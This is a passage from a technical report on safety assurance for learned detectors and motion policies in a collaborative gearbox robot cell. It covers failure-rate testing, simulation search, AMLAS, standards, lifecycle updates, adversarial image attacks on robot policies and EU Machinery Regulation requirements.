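A test can also allow some failures if the target is modest. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2% of signs. With 100,000 test images, the detector passes at 99.99% confidence if it misses fewer than 149. The permitted miss rate is 40,000 times the rate permitted for the gearbox cell.

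All these figures assume that each kind of case occurs as often in the test as in production. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes assigning probabilities to the operating conditions and drawing test cases at random according to them. Existing test cases often follow a different distribution from production. Testing on a collection of hard cases, like Fraunhofer's, finds weaknesses faster but does not measure the miss rate in production.

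Experience from other installations could supply more hours, under strict conditions. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), by Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland and Braband of Siemens, examines when a product's operating history can support a failure rate that includes software errors. The environment must trigger errors more or less at random, be typical of the intended use and stay stable. Someone must also record all operating time and notice every failure. Even the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

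Their examples show how operating experience can mislead. They roughly estimate that the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had 50,000 accident-free operating hours before its first massive overdose in 1985. The Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, but its flight path involved greater horizontal acceleration. This triggered an old error that destroyed the rocket on its first flight.

Schäbe and Braband also say that a component usually has to be treated as a different one after a bug fix. Retraining a detector would therefore reset its count of hours to zero. A manufacturer with 1,000 similar cells could collect 3 million hours in about four months of continuous operation if nobody changed the detector, but people would already be relying on it during that time.

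### Can a perception error have a failure rate?

Some safety engineers object to the whole calculation because missed detections are usually systematic, and functional-safety standards assign failure rates only to random failures. The standards address systematic errors through a careful development process instead. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) separately argues that functional-safety analysis for cars looks for faults and was not designed for the performance limits of AI.

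Others want to use failure rates. KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety standards, says in *Safe machines* (2021) that the old rule that random faults occur only in hardware no longer holds for most machine learning. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests treating a learned component's error probability much like that of hardware, whose failure rate also varies with temperature. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, list a measured rate of dangerous failures as one of five routes to functional safety, alongside monitoring, redundancy, an assessed development process and proven use.

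The most careful defence comes from Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, but the images arrive unpredictably. If image $x$ occurs with probability $P(x)$, the probability of failure is the combined probability of all images that the network gets wrong:

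$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x\ \text{wrong}} P(x)$$

Pai applies this to a camera system that warns pilots about "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The system must not fail to confirm a sign in more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms a sign that it detects in at least six. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 12.4% per image would just meet the target, so Pai sets the limit at 10%. Checking the 10% figure to within 1.2 percentage points takes at least 26,393 independent samples under a deliberately pessimistic formula.

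Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent, so he uses the model only to set requirements, which developers then have to verify with realistic image sequences. This restriction is essential. Suppose a network misses one sign in ten in every image of that sign and detects the other nine perfectly. It misses 10% of images, which meets the requirement for single images, but it also fails to confirm 10% of the signs, 500 times the permitted rate.

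Pai's definition seems sound, and it answers the objection that a deterministic network cannot have a failure probability. For the gearbox cell, the failure rate should be given per whole entry, not per image, and for stated operating conditions. Even then, the rate does not identify the causes of failures. A detector that misses everyone in a fire-protection suit could meet the target while hardly anyone wears one, then fail repeatedly when the firm issues them to the whole shift. Testers therefore need to count every miss and also investigate it as a systematic fault.

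### Searching for dangerous behaviour in simulation

Testers can search for failures where they are most likely instead of waiting for them. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020), Huck, Ledermann and Kröger used an optimisation program to generate high-risk behaviour by a simulated worker. They developed this search further in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021), where a worker brings parts to a robot arm and a driverless vehicle takes the finished ones away.

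A work cycle has six steps, and at each step the simulated worker can walk to the other station, pick up a part, wait or put the part down. This gives 4,096 sequences. Testing five values each for walking speed and the two coordinates of the place where the worker puts the part would require 512,000 simulations. The researchers reduced the number as follows:

1. Discard impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking one up. This left 266.
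2. Simulate the remaining sequences at normal speed, starting with those closest to the correct routine.
3. Score the risk of each from the robot's speed, its distance from the worker and the force of any collision.
4. Use the remaining simulations to vary the worker's speed and placement of the part in risky sequences, looking for something worse.

A sequence counted as hazardous if it could lead to a collision with more than 70% of the permitted force. The researchers had built safety flaws into the cell on purpose. These are the average numbers of hazardous sequences found in ten attempts:

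| Search method | 300 simulations | 500 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 26.7 |
| Riskiest sequences first | 16.9 | **34.0** |
| Random, but favouring risky sequences | 11.9 | 23.7 |

With 500 simulations, a search that started with the riskiest sequences found 27% more than random search. With 300, it found no more than random search, probably because the first pass got only 180 of them, too few to try all 266 sequences. Many of the 34 sequences may expose the same flaw, so 34 is not a count of separate flaws.

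Huck and colleagues stress that their method can find violations but cannot guarantee safety. They did not run an exhaustive search, so the number of hazardous sequences they missed is unknown. Similarly, Rueß and Burton say that failing to find an input that fools a neural network does not give any explicit level of confidence that no such input exists.

The method also assumes that the robots and sensors always react the same way to the same worker behaviour. Huck and colleagues justify this by noting that industrial robots usually follow fixed programs. The assumption is less plausible for a learned detector, whose output may change with the light or the worker's clothes. Testers could let the search choose when the detector misses the worker and for how long. They would then learn which misses are most dangerous without simulating realistic images, but they would not learn how often such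 misses occur.

### From simulation to the factory

Simulation is especially useful for events that nobody can stage safely. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses photorealistic rooms, simulated people and exact contact signals to test whether AI models recognise an approaching collision. Simulated people are the weak point of such tests. *HRIBench* (2026), another simulated test, acknowledges that its avatars cannot fully capture the variability and ambiguity of real behaviour. The worker model used by Huck and colleagues does not leave its walking path, so the search could not find hazards that arise when someone takes a shortcut.

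A digital twin, a simulation matched to one particular installation, can reduce some of these differences. For the gearbox cell, it could use the real layout, measured stopping distances and recorded sensor delays. Its results for distances and timing should match the real cell fairly well, because engineers can check them with a few measurements. Its results for the detector are less reliable, because they depend on how closely the simulated images resemble real images of oily gloves, reflections and low winter sun.

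Simulating 60 million entries would not replace testing 60 million real ones, because the detector may miss entries in reality that it handles correctly in simulation. The real miss rate can exceed the simulated one by as much as the share of such entries. To estimate this share, testers could recreate a random sample of simulated entries in the real cell. If they compared 300 and found no such case, they would have shown only that the share is below 1%. Proving that it is small enough for level d would again take tens of millions of real entries.

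### Recorded data and the LiHRA collisions

Recordings avoid the problem of artificial images, but they rarely contain accidents. In *LiHRA*, Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025) compared eight earlier datasets of people and robots and found that only two included both intended contact and accidental collisions. Their dataset combines 3D lidar measurements with the robot's joint data and the positions of a person's head, hands and shoulders. Trackers worn on the body measured these positions to within a centimetre, so the reference data do not contain the errors of another learned detector.

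The recordings show a robot handing over boxes, a person polishing boxes that the robot holds, and a person standing near the moving robot. Each activity has a safe version and one with a staged collision. The 4,431 lidar images, taken at about ten a second, cover about seven minutes of activity.

Plahl and colleagues estimated forces from the robot's joint data. The handover collision produced a pronounced peak, but the other two collisions were harder to distinguish from ordinary contact because the arm yielded and stopped before the force grew large. Such recordings are useful because a contact detector tested only on hard impacts might seem better than it is.

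LiHRA is far too small to establish a failure rate. Even if all 4,431 images were independent, a perfect result would show only that the miss rate is below about one in 1,500. The dataset contains three collisions, all in a laboratory, and the researchers had told the actor to behave as if each were an accident. Developers can use LiHRA to compare methods and find mistakes, but it cannot represent the clothing, clutter and habits of a particular factory.

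### Proofs about neural networks

A proof could cover cases that no test reaches. Rashid could prove properties of a safety monitor for every input because the monitor has a short, complete set of rules. A person detector has no such rules, so engineers have to find narrower properties to prove.

One of these is local resilience. For a given image $x$, the network $f$ has to give the same or a similar answer for every image $x'$ that differs by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

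$$d(x, x') < \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') \approx f(x)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two images. A proof might show that slight sensor noise cannot make a particular worker disappear from the output. It would not cover the same worker crouching, because crouching changes the image far too much. Kurzidem and colleagues give the example of a looser property, that very small amounts of noise must not cause more than 0.01% new errors. One new error in 10,000 images is still a lot for a detector that triggers a protective stop.

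Rueß and Burton would rather derive the property from the safety of the whole system. Engineers start from the situations that must remain safe and work backwards through the controller to find out what it needs from the detector. In the gearbox cell, the detector would need to report the worker's position to within 0.15 m, no later than 0.25 s after the worker crosses the line, but would not need to recognise gloves or identify the worker. This gives testers a precise requirement, although proving that the detector meets it would require a mathematical description of every image in which a worker might appear. Rueß and Burton say their ideas need further development and tests on real systems.

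Proofs look more practical for small networks with a few numerical inputs. If a network estimated the arm's stopping distance from its speed, load and posture, engineers might be able to prove that the estimate never falls below a known physical bound.

### Trials in the real cell

Only a trial in the finished cell includes its actual lighting, layout and people. Before the detector has any control over the stop, the integrator can run it alongside the laser scanner, which continues to protect the workers. Each entry that only the scanner detects is a possible miss by the detector. To find entries that both sensors miss, people would also have to review some independent video.

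The difficult cases will be rare in ordinary production, so testers should also stage them, such as a person crouching behind the bench, carrying a large housing or wearing new protective clothing. The arm can stay at rest during these tests because testers need only the detector's output. They should report staged and ordinary entries in separate tables, because mixing them would distort the miss rate.

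Sixty days of two-shift production at 20 entries an hour would provide 19,200 entries. If the detector missed none, the integrator could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 6,400 under the conditions of the trial. That could justify using the detector to slow the arm before the scanner has to stop it. To replace the scanner, the detector would need a miss rate about 3,000 times lower.

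## What new work does trustworthiness assurance require over the robot's life?

A trial in the finished cell shows how one version of the detector performed in one factory over a few months. The arm may then work for many years while the firm changes its products, the supplier retrains the detector and somebody replaces a camera. Any of these changes can make earlier test results irrelevant. Assurance therefore continues for as long as the robot works, and several organisations have to share it.

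### Who does what

ISO 10218 already separates the robot maker's duties (Part 1) from the integrator's (Part 2). Learned components add a supplier who trains the model. They also give the employer more to do, because the factory keeps changing after the integrator has left. The law may assign responsibility differently, but the parties could divide the practical work in the gearbox cell like this:

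| Party | Before production | During production |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Documents stopping times, forces and built-in safety functions | Reports faults and software changes |
| Model supplier | Trains the detector; documents its data, test results and known weaknesses | Announces each new version and supplies the evidence for it |
| Integrator | Assesses the risks, sets the operating conditions, tests the finished cell | Reassesses the cell after a change |
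| Employer | Describes the real tasks, people and lighting; trains the workers | Keeps the cell within its operating conditions; records misses and near misses |

The supplier's evidence is probably the hardest to get. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* that a collaborative robot contains parts from several vendors, who may in turn use other vendors' products, and that the documents a safety argument needs may be poor or missing. An integrator who does not know whether the training images included crouching workers can only test the detector as a black box. The integrator can demand this information more easily before buying the detector than afterwards.

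### What each AMLAS stage produces

The best-known process for this work is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe six stages that run alongside the development of a learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. These are the main ones:

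| Stage | Main outputs | Example from the gearbox cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | Report a worker early enough for the arm to slow down |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are the right ones | Position error below 0.15 m; a maximum miss rate |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, three separate datasets and a log of how they were made | Images with gloves, crouching workers and low winter sun |
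| 4. Model learning | The trained model, a development log and internal test results | The chosen detector and the reasons for choosing it |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results and a log | Results on recordings the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors and the results of integration tests | Known kinds of miss, and how the cell responds to each |

Every stage also ends with a written part of the safety argument. Developers may have to return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that the detector misses workers in bright sunlight, they may need new images or even different requirements.

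In the first stage, the integrator can set less demanding requirements for the detector if a conventional component provides backup, as the laser scanner would in the gearbox cell. Hawkins and colleagues also exclude timing from the model's own requirements because it depends on the hardware. The integrator therefore has to check the 0.25 s limit on the computer that will run the detector in the cell.

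The data stage involves checking whether the images match the real cell, cover its range of conditions, have correct labels and include enough of each kind of case. Labels can matter as much as the choice of model. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors when specialists resolved disagreements about labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

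In the fifth stage, the testers look for realistic ways to make the detector fail, and they hide their recordings from the developers.

AMLAS specifies what developers should document, but not how well the component has to perform. One of its examples requires a detector to identify people in a defined area with 93% accuracy, which would be far too low for a protective stop. The process also depends on the system-level safety requirements being correct, so it does not correct a risk assessment that overlooked a hazard.

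The process mainly covers components trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. That suits the person detector but not a motion policy that learns by trial and error, because such a policy creates its own data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. Where the policy learns in simulation, the data requirements apply to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the real operating conditions.

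Imrie and colleagues also judge whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The same approach makes sense for the gearbox arm, where several movements that look harmless on their own could end with a hand between the gripper and the housing.

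### Updating the risk assessment

AMLAS starts from a risk assessment, which can become outdated. A group of Austrian and Italian researchers proposed a process that keeps revising it. In Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, the example is an arm that sorts objects from a conveyor belt and learns the categories from an operator's gestures while it works. The process has five steps:

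1. Describe a risky situation, such as close interaction, and the event to avoid, such as too little distance between the person and the arm.
2. List the features of the surroundings that affect the learned component, such as lighting or the person's speed, and give each a range.
3. Search in simulation for combinations that cause the event.
4. Use the results to update the risk model, including which features matter most and which values are dangerous.
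5. Retrain the component or restrict the surroundings, then repeat the search.

*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) reports an early result in which the simulated operator and arm came too close together when the search increased the conveyor's speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. An integrator could respond with a limit on the conveyor's speed, which is much easier to verify than a retrained network.

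What the researchers call runtime evidence comes from simulated runs, and both papers describe a plan more than a finished method. Their way of estimating probability also needs care, because Camilli and colleagues suggest that the wider the range of dangerous values, the more likely the event. Suppose the detector fails between 100 and 300 lux, in a possible range of 100 to 10,000 lux. That is about 2% of the range, but the light on a badly lit night shift might stay between 100 and 300 lux throughout. To estimate the probability, the employer would have to record how often each condition occurs in the factory.

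Production records could be used in the same process. When only the scanner reports an entry, the recorded light, clothing and posture would show where to search next.

### What the AI safety standards add

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI and offers general guidance. Four other documents go further in different directions:

| Document | Scope | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Autonomous and cognitive systems in any sector | Treats safety together with other aspects of trustworthiness |
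| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | A full AI safety life cycle, including data, operation and retraining |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including AI-based ones | Safety principles organised around a safety case |
| Draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety in any sector | More detailed guidance, including security threats, and worked examples |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most useful document for a robot cell that will change over the years. It has clauses on collecting data in the field, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a model. It also proposes a model of how errors arise in AI systems. But it leaves hazard analysis to other vehicle standards, and ISO concedes that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements. A robot integrator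 can adopt the life cycle but has to identify the hazards and set the acceptance criteria.

Using several of these documents together is also difficult. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) finds little guidance on combining the vehicle standards, which can lead to duplicated work and inconsistent practice. The paper merges three of them into one life cycle, in which any update to a model or the system's configuration triggers a review of the safety assumptions. Its example is a neural network that replaces the position sensor in an electric motor. A robot maker that used such a network in an arm's joints would also take on the duties of a model supplier.

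The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 is probably the closest fit for industrial robots because it is not limited to vehicles. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, Part 2 covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. Part 3 will give examples of application. The comment round on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and Part 3 was still at the committee draft stage in late May. Integrators can use the drafts for orientation, but the text may still change.

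### What to repeat after a change

Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage for every later update as well as for the first installation. How much of the earlier work the parties must repeat depends on which assumptions the change affects. For the gearbox cell, the AMLAS inputs and the ISO 10218 tests suggest the following:

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
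| Retraining | Every test result for the old weights | Data checks, verification, calibration of the monitors, trial alongside the scanner |
| New camera | The match between old images and new ones; delay and position error | Recordings with the new camera, verification, timing and position measurements, monitor settings |
| New workpiece | Risk assessment, stopping data, the camera's view of the worker, tests of the motion policy | Risk assessment, stopping tests with the new load, staged tests with a worker carrying the part, policy tests |
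| Supplier's model update | The same as retraining, plus anything the supplier has not disclosed | Review of the supplier's evidence, then the integrator's own tests as after retraining |

After retraining, testers need to compare the old and new detectors case by case and investigate each new miss, because the average score can improve even when the update introduces new faults. Suppose the old detector missed 10 of 10,000 recorded entries by workers and the new one misses 8. If the old detector had found 5 of those 8 workers, the update has caused 5 new misses.

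Retraining also uses up test data. Once the developers have seen the images on which the detector failed, they can train on them, so the next verification needs new recordings. If each version also has to run alongside the scanner for 60 production days, a factory with 240 such days a year can approve at most four versions annually. It therefore makes sense to release several improvements together.

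The work needed after a camera change depends on which sensor triggers the protective stop. If the detector triggers it and the new camera adds 0.05 s of delay, the separation distance grows from 1.65 m to 1.78 m. If the scanner triggers it, the scanner's distance of 1.16 m remains valid. The cell would then lose some production time when the detector reports late, because the arm would slow down later and stop abruptly more often. Keeping the scanner as the trigger therefore makes every later update of the detector easier to approve.

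A new workpiece can affect the scanner's distance too, even if nobody changes the software. Suppose a heavier gear increases the arm's stopping time from 0.30 s to 0.40 s and its stopping distance from 0.15 m to 0.20 m. The scanner's distance then increases from 1.16 m to 1.37 m. A larger housing may also hide the worker who carries it, which was one of the difficult situations in the Fraunhofer test. The motion policy may grip an unfamiliar part badly, and sharper edges make contact more dangerous.

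A supplier's update is the hardest change to assess. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that a supplier may provide a correction only as a finished program, without the documents needed to judge it. The integrator should therefore switch off automatic updates, keep the approved version so that it can be restored, and treat an undocumented update as a new detector.

Software can organise some of this work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems that link the monitoring of a deployed model to its certification, so that a change in conditions triggers the collection of new evidence and a new safety evaluation. Such a system could stop people from forgetting a test, but it cannot replace the person who crouches behind the bench. It also responds only to recorded changes, so the employer still needs a rule that nobody moves the bench,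 replaces the lamps or issues new work clothes without telling the person responsible for the cell.

### Where security and safety conflict

Testing every change takes time, and a security patch may be urgent. If the employer installs the patch at once, the cell runs software that nobody has tested for safety, but an attacker may exploit the known weakness during any delay. Gleirscher and colleagues observe that people routinely install patches without considering their effects on safety, and that manufacturers are rarely equipped to judge such cases quickly. If the gearbox cell can work offline, the employer could disconnect it from the network and run the approved software until the tests are complete. The parties should agree on what to do before the first urgent patch arrives.

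Other security measures can interfere with safety during operation:

- Access control may block data that a safety function needs.
- Extensive logging helps investigators after an attack or accident, but can slow down critical software or even bring it to a halt.
- Shutting down a compromised component may create a hazard of its own, for instance if the gripper loses its signal while holding a gear.

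The two disciplines also measure risk differently. Safety engineers multiply the likelihood of harm by its severity, while security engineers consider the threat, the attacker's access and the effects on the business. A security team might give low priority to a fault that makes a screen show the wrong robot status, because it leaks no secrets, even though it could kill a worker who believes that the arm has stopped.

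Gleirscher and colleagues favour letting the two teams work separately but exchange information and settle conflicts at agreed points. For the gearbox cell, sensible points would be the risk assessment, the choice of network connections and every update. This preserves each team's expertise, but it only works if each team knows which of its decisions affect the other.

Learned components add another way to attack a robot. An attacker who can alter the camera images may be able to change the robot's movements without touching its control software. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, tested this on two learned motion policies, called ACT and Baku. They built nine simulated tasks and collected 2,400 sequences of images and actions to develop and test the attacks. An attack counted as successful if the robot broke a safety rule based on ISO/TS 15066, whether or not it completed its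 task. With 20 test runs per task, the results average out as follows:

| Safety violation | ACT | Baku | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tool too close to a person | 60% | 83% | 72% |
| Object moving too fast or released too early | 43% | 60% | 52% |
| Collision with surrounding objects | 47% | 53% | 50% |

The paper's introduction gives different averages (52%, 67% and 50%), but by either count attacks succeeded at least half the time in every category. In one task, altering about one image in three worked as well as altering all of them, so spot checks of the images may not be a good defence. The researchers also replayed attacked sequences on a real arm holding a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned towards a nearby person and approached them.

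These rates assume that the attacker knows how the policy works internally. When the researchers attacked ACT using only a substitute model, the success rate fell from 50% to 10%. Keeping the model's weights secret therefore helps, but a 10% success rate is still far too high. The arm in the physical trials also replayed recorded actions instead of responding to live images, so those trials show the possible harm better than they show a complete attack.

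The experiments did not include an independent safety layer. In the gearbox cell, the laser scanner would still stop an arm that moved towards the worker, unless the attacker could also manipulate the scanner. The scanner would not stop the policy from releasing a gear too early. If the detector used the same camera as the policy, one attack might affect both. Separate cameras and networks would make such an attack harder, as would running the models inside the factory instead of sending images to a remote server.

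### What workers understand and expect

Workers also need to know what the robot is likely to do and what protects them. Gleirscher and colleagues note that people cannot see a robot planning its movements, so they may find them hard to predict. A learned policy may make prediction harder by taking a different path each cycle. The employer should explain which areas the arm can reach, what the scanner does, and that the detector is not meant to protect them.

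If the detector misses an entry only once every 50 hours, even a well-informed worker will reasonably come to expect the arm to slow the next time. Adigun and colleagues add that operators often have to rely on learned components with little or no feedback about how well the components perform in their own workplace. A lamp that lights up when the detector locates someone would provide such feedback, but workers might start watching the lamp instead of the arm.

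Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider over-reliance whenever a person is supposed to catch a component's errors. In the gearbox cell, the safety argument should not depend on the worker stepping back after a missed detection.

Workers can also report movements that make them uneasy, and developers may use these reports to train the robot. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) screened 199 records on this kind of training and found 20 studies that examined its effects on both people and robots. Five of them measured mental load, but only one measured trust and only one measured perceived safety. Researchers have so far paid less attention to the effects on people than to how well the robot learns.

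The researchers then ran an experiment in virtual reality. Participants sorted objects in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot brought and removed crates, and they rated whether it kept enough distance from others. One group could open the rating window at any time, while the other saw it after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor.

| | Participant chooses when to rate | System asks for a rating |
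|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Average ratings per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of positive ratings | 78% | 93% |

Participants' unprompted ratings, though fewer, matched their later answers about perceived safety much better than their prompted ratings did. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people need to respond when something bothers them, because a later prompt mostly captures the last few seconds. The prompts also appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers.

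The groups did not differ credibly in mental load, but with 44 people the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also lasted at most 15 minutes, so it provides little evidence about an eight-hour shift. The participants worked at the research institute and had no reason to fear for their jobs if they criticised the robot. The researchers excluded four others who gave no ratings, but an employer in a factory could easily mistake missing ratings for satisfaction.

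For the gearbox cell, these results suggest that a button at the workbench would be better than regular questions on a screen. Workers could use it to report unpleasant movements that no sensor records as dangerous. However, the developers should not use these reports to change the policy during production, because that would bypass the tests required after retraining. Workers' comfort near the arm also does not justify shortening the separation distance.

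### What the cameras record

Images from a safety camera could also show how fast each worker fits a seal and how long each break lasts. Gleirscher and colleagues call for informed consent to such monitoring, but consent means little if a worker expects trouble for refusing. A firm rule against using the images to assess performance would protect workers better.

Security measures can increase surveillance of workers. Gleirscher and colleagues were investigating continuous identification through hand movements, eye movements and heart signals to make sure that only trained people operate a robot. They also suggest that access control could prevent overly long shifts, which might protect workers from fatigue but would require a record of when each person works. The detector needs only a person's position, so the integrator can keep it separate from any system that identifies people.

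The cell could also process images locally and delete most of them immediately, keeping only short clips in which the scanner and detector disagree. With one ten-second clip an hour, the employer would store about 0.3% of the footage. Finding entries that both sensors missed still requires some continuous video, which the employer could limit to an announced trial period and delete after review.

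### Taking the cell out of service

When the firm retires the cell, the employer should delete the remaining images of workers and revoke the robot's network access. The ISO 10218 risk assessment also covers disposal. If the firm instead moves the arm and detector to another production line, the old approval no longer applies, because the people, lighting and tasks are different. The integrator has to start again from the first AMLAS stage, although much of the earlier evidence may be reusable. In either case, the log of known misses is worth keeping, because testers of the next detector can start with the difficult situations it lists.

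## What do the law and certifiers require?

The parties to a robot cell can agree on who tests what, but the law determines who is responsible for the result and whether an outsider must check it. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

The Regulation places most duties on the manufacturer of the finished machine. For the gearbox cell, this is normally the integrator, or the employer if it builds the cell for its own use. The manufacturer assesses the risks, shows that the cell meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For most machines, the manufacturer does all of this without an outside body.

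Annex I lists the exceptions. Manufacturers of products in Part A must always involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation appointed to assess products before sale. Two of the six entries in Part A cover safety components, and systems embedded in machinery, "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

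Several requirements in Annex III matter for a robot with learned components. The machine must not drop or eject a piece it is holding, such as a badly gripped gear. Protection against contact and psychological stress must suit people and machines that share a space. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. These machines must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. An employer who deletes most camera images immediately could probably meet this requirement by keeping the detector's outputs.

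### Does a frozen detector count as self-evolving?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A detector with frozen weights changed during training but does not change in the factory, so lawyers and certifiers can disagree about whether the term covers it.

On the narrow reading, the term covers only systems that can still learn after sale. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, takes the Regulation's vocabulary to refer to autonomy and self-learning. Annex III supports this reading because it mentions a machine's "learning phase" and hazards from its intended evolution after sale. Recital 55 in the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), also supports it because it exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions.

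The legislative history is less helpful. *The interplay between the new machinery regulation and artificial intelligence* (2022), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that one proposed amendment would have limited the Regulation to AI that can evolve during regular operation, excluding static systems. The final entries in Annex I do not contain this wording, but the legislators may have rejected it or thought it unnecessary.

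The testing company Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* defends the broad reading. It argues that the Regulation classifies systems by what they can do, so a model trained before sale may also count. A longer version, published by Cristal Standards (2025), explicitly includes networks whose parameters stay fixed in operation, on the grounds that a trained model's behaviour is hard to predict whether or not training continues. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and so has a commercial interest in this reading.

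The argument still has some force. Recital 54 justifies third-party assessment by the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems, and a frozen person detector is opaque and dependent on data. The exemption in recital 55 fits such a detector poorly, because nobody programmed it to recognise a crouching worker. The broad reading therefore fits the legislators' stated reasons better, although the narrow one is closer to the ordinary meaning of "evolving".

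The Commission is preparing a guide that could settle the matter in practice. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, none of them on AI. The drafting group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so a court could still decide differently.

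### When a frozen detector needs a notified body

The narrow reading does not free every frozen detector from outside assessment. The result also depends on how the detector reaches the market and what the cell uses it for:

| Learned detector in the gearbox cell | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning in use and triggers the protective stop | Notified body | Notified body |
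| Frozen, sold separately as a protective device | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all requirements | Notified body |
| Frozen, developed by the integrator as part of the cell, triggers the protective stop | Probably the integrator's own assessment | Notified body, for the detector only |
| Frozen, only helps to schedule tasks while a scanner triggers the stop | No notified body for the detector | No notified body for the detector |

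For now, the supplier of a separately sold detector needs a notified body under either reading. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, reports that no harmonised standard under the Regulation yet addresses AI. The supplier therefore cannot use the exception in Part B. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of about 670 existing standards. The Commission plans to restrict their legal effect where they do not cover new requirements, including those on AI safety. Once suitable standards exist, a supplier could avoid the notified body, but only under the narrow reading.

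The third case makes the biggest difference. The Regulation defines a safety component as something placed on the market independently. Part A also explicitly covers learning systems embedded in a machine, but the Part B entry for person detectors does not. An integrator who trains a detector for one cell and then freezes it may therefore face less outside scrutiny than a specialist who sells the same detector to hundreds of customers. Both must meet the same safety requirements.

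Under recital 54, a machine does not need a new third-party assessment just because it contains a learning safety component that a notified body has already assessed.

### What a certificate covers

Notified bodies have agreed that their assessment of an embedded learning system covers only that system, not the complete machine (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)*, 2026). A certificate for the detector therefore does not show that the integrator calculated the separation distance of 1.65 m correctly.

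Certificates issued under the Regulation last at most five years. Those issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the products must still meet any new requirements that apply to them. Under the Commission's minutes, manufacturers can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, only cybersecurity or both.

Updates can also change who is legally responsible. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary, such as a new protective device that requires changes to the existing safety control system.

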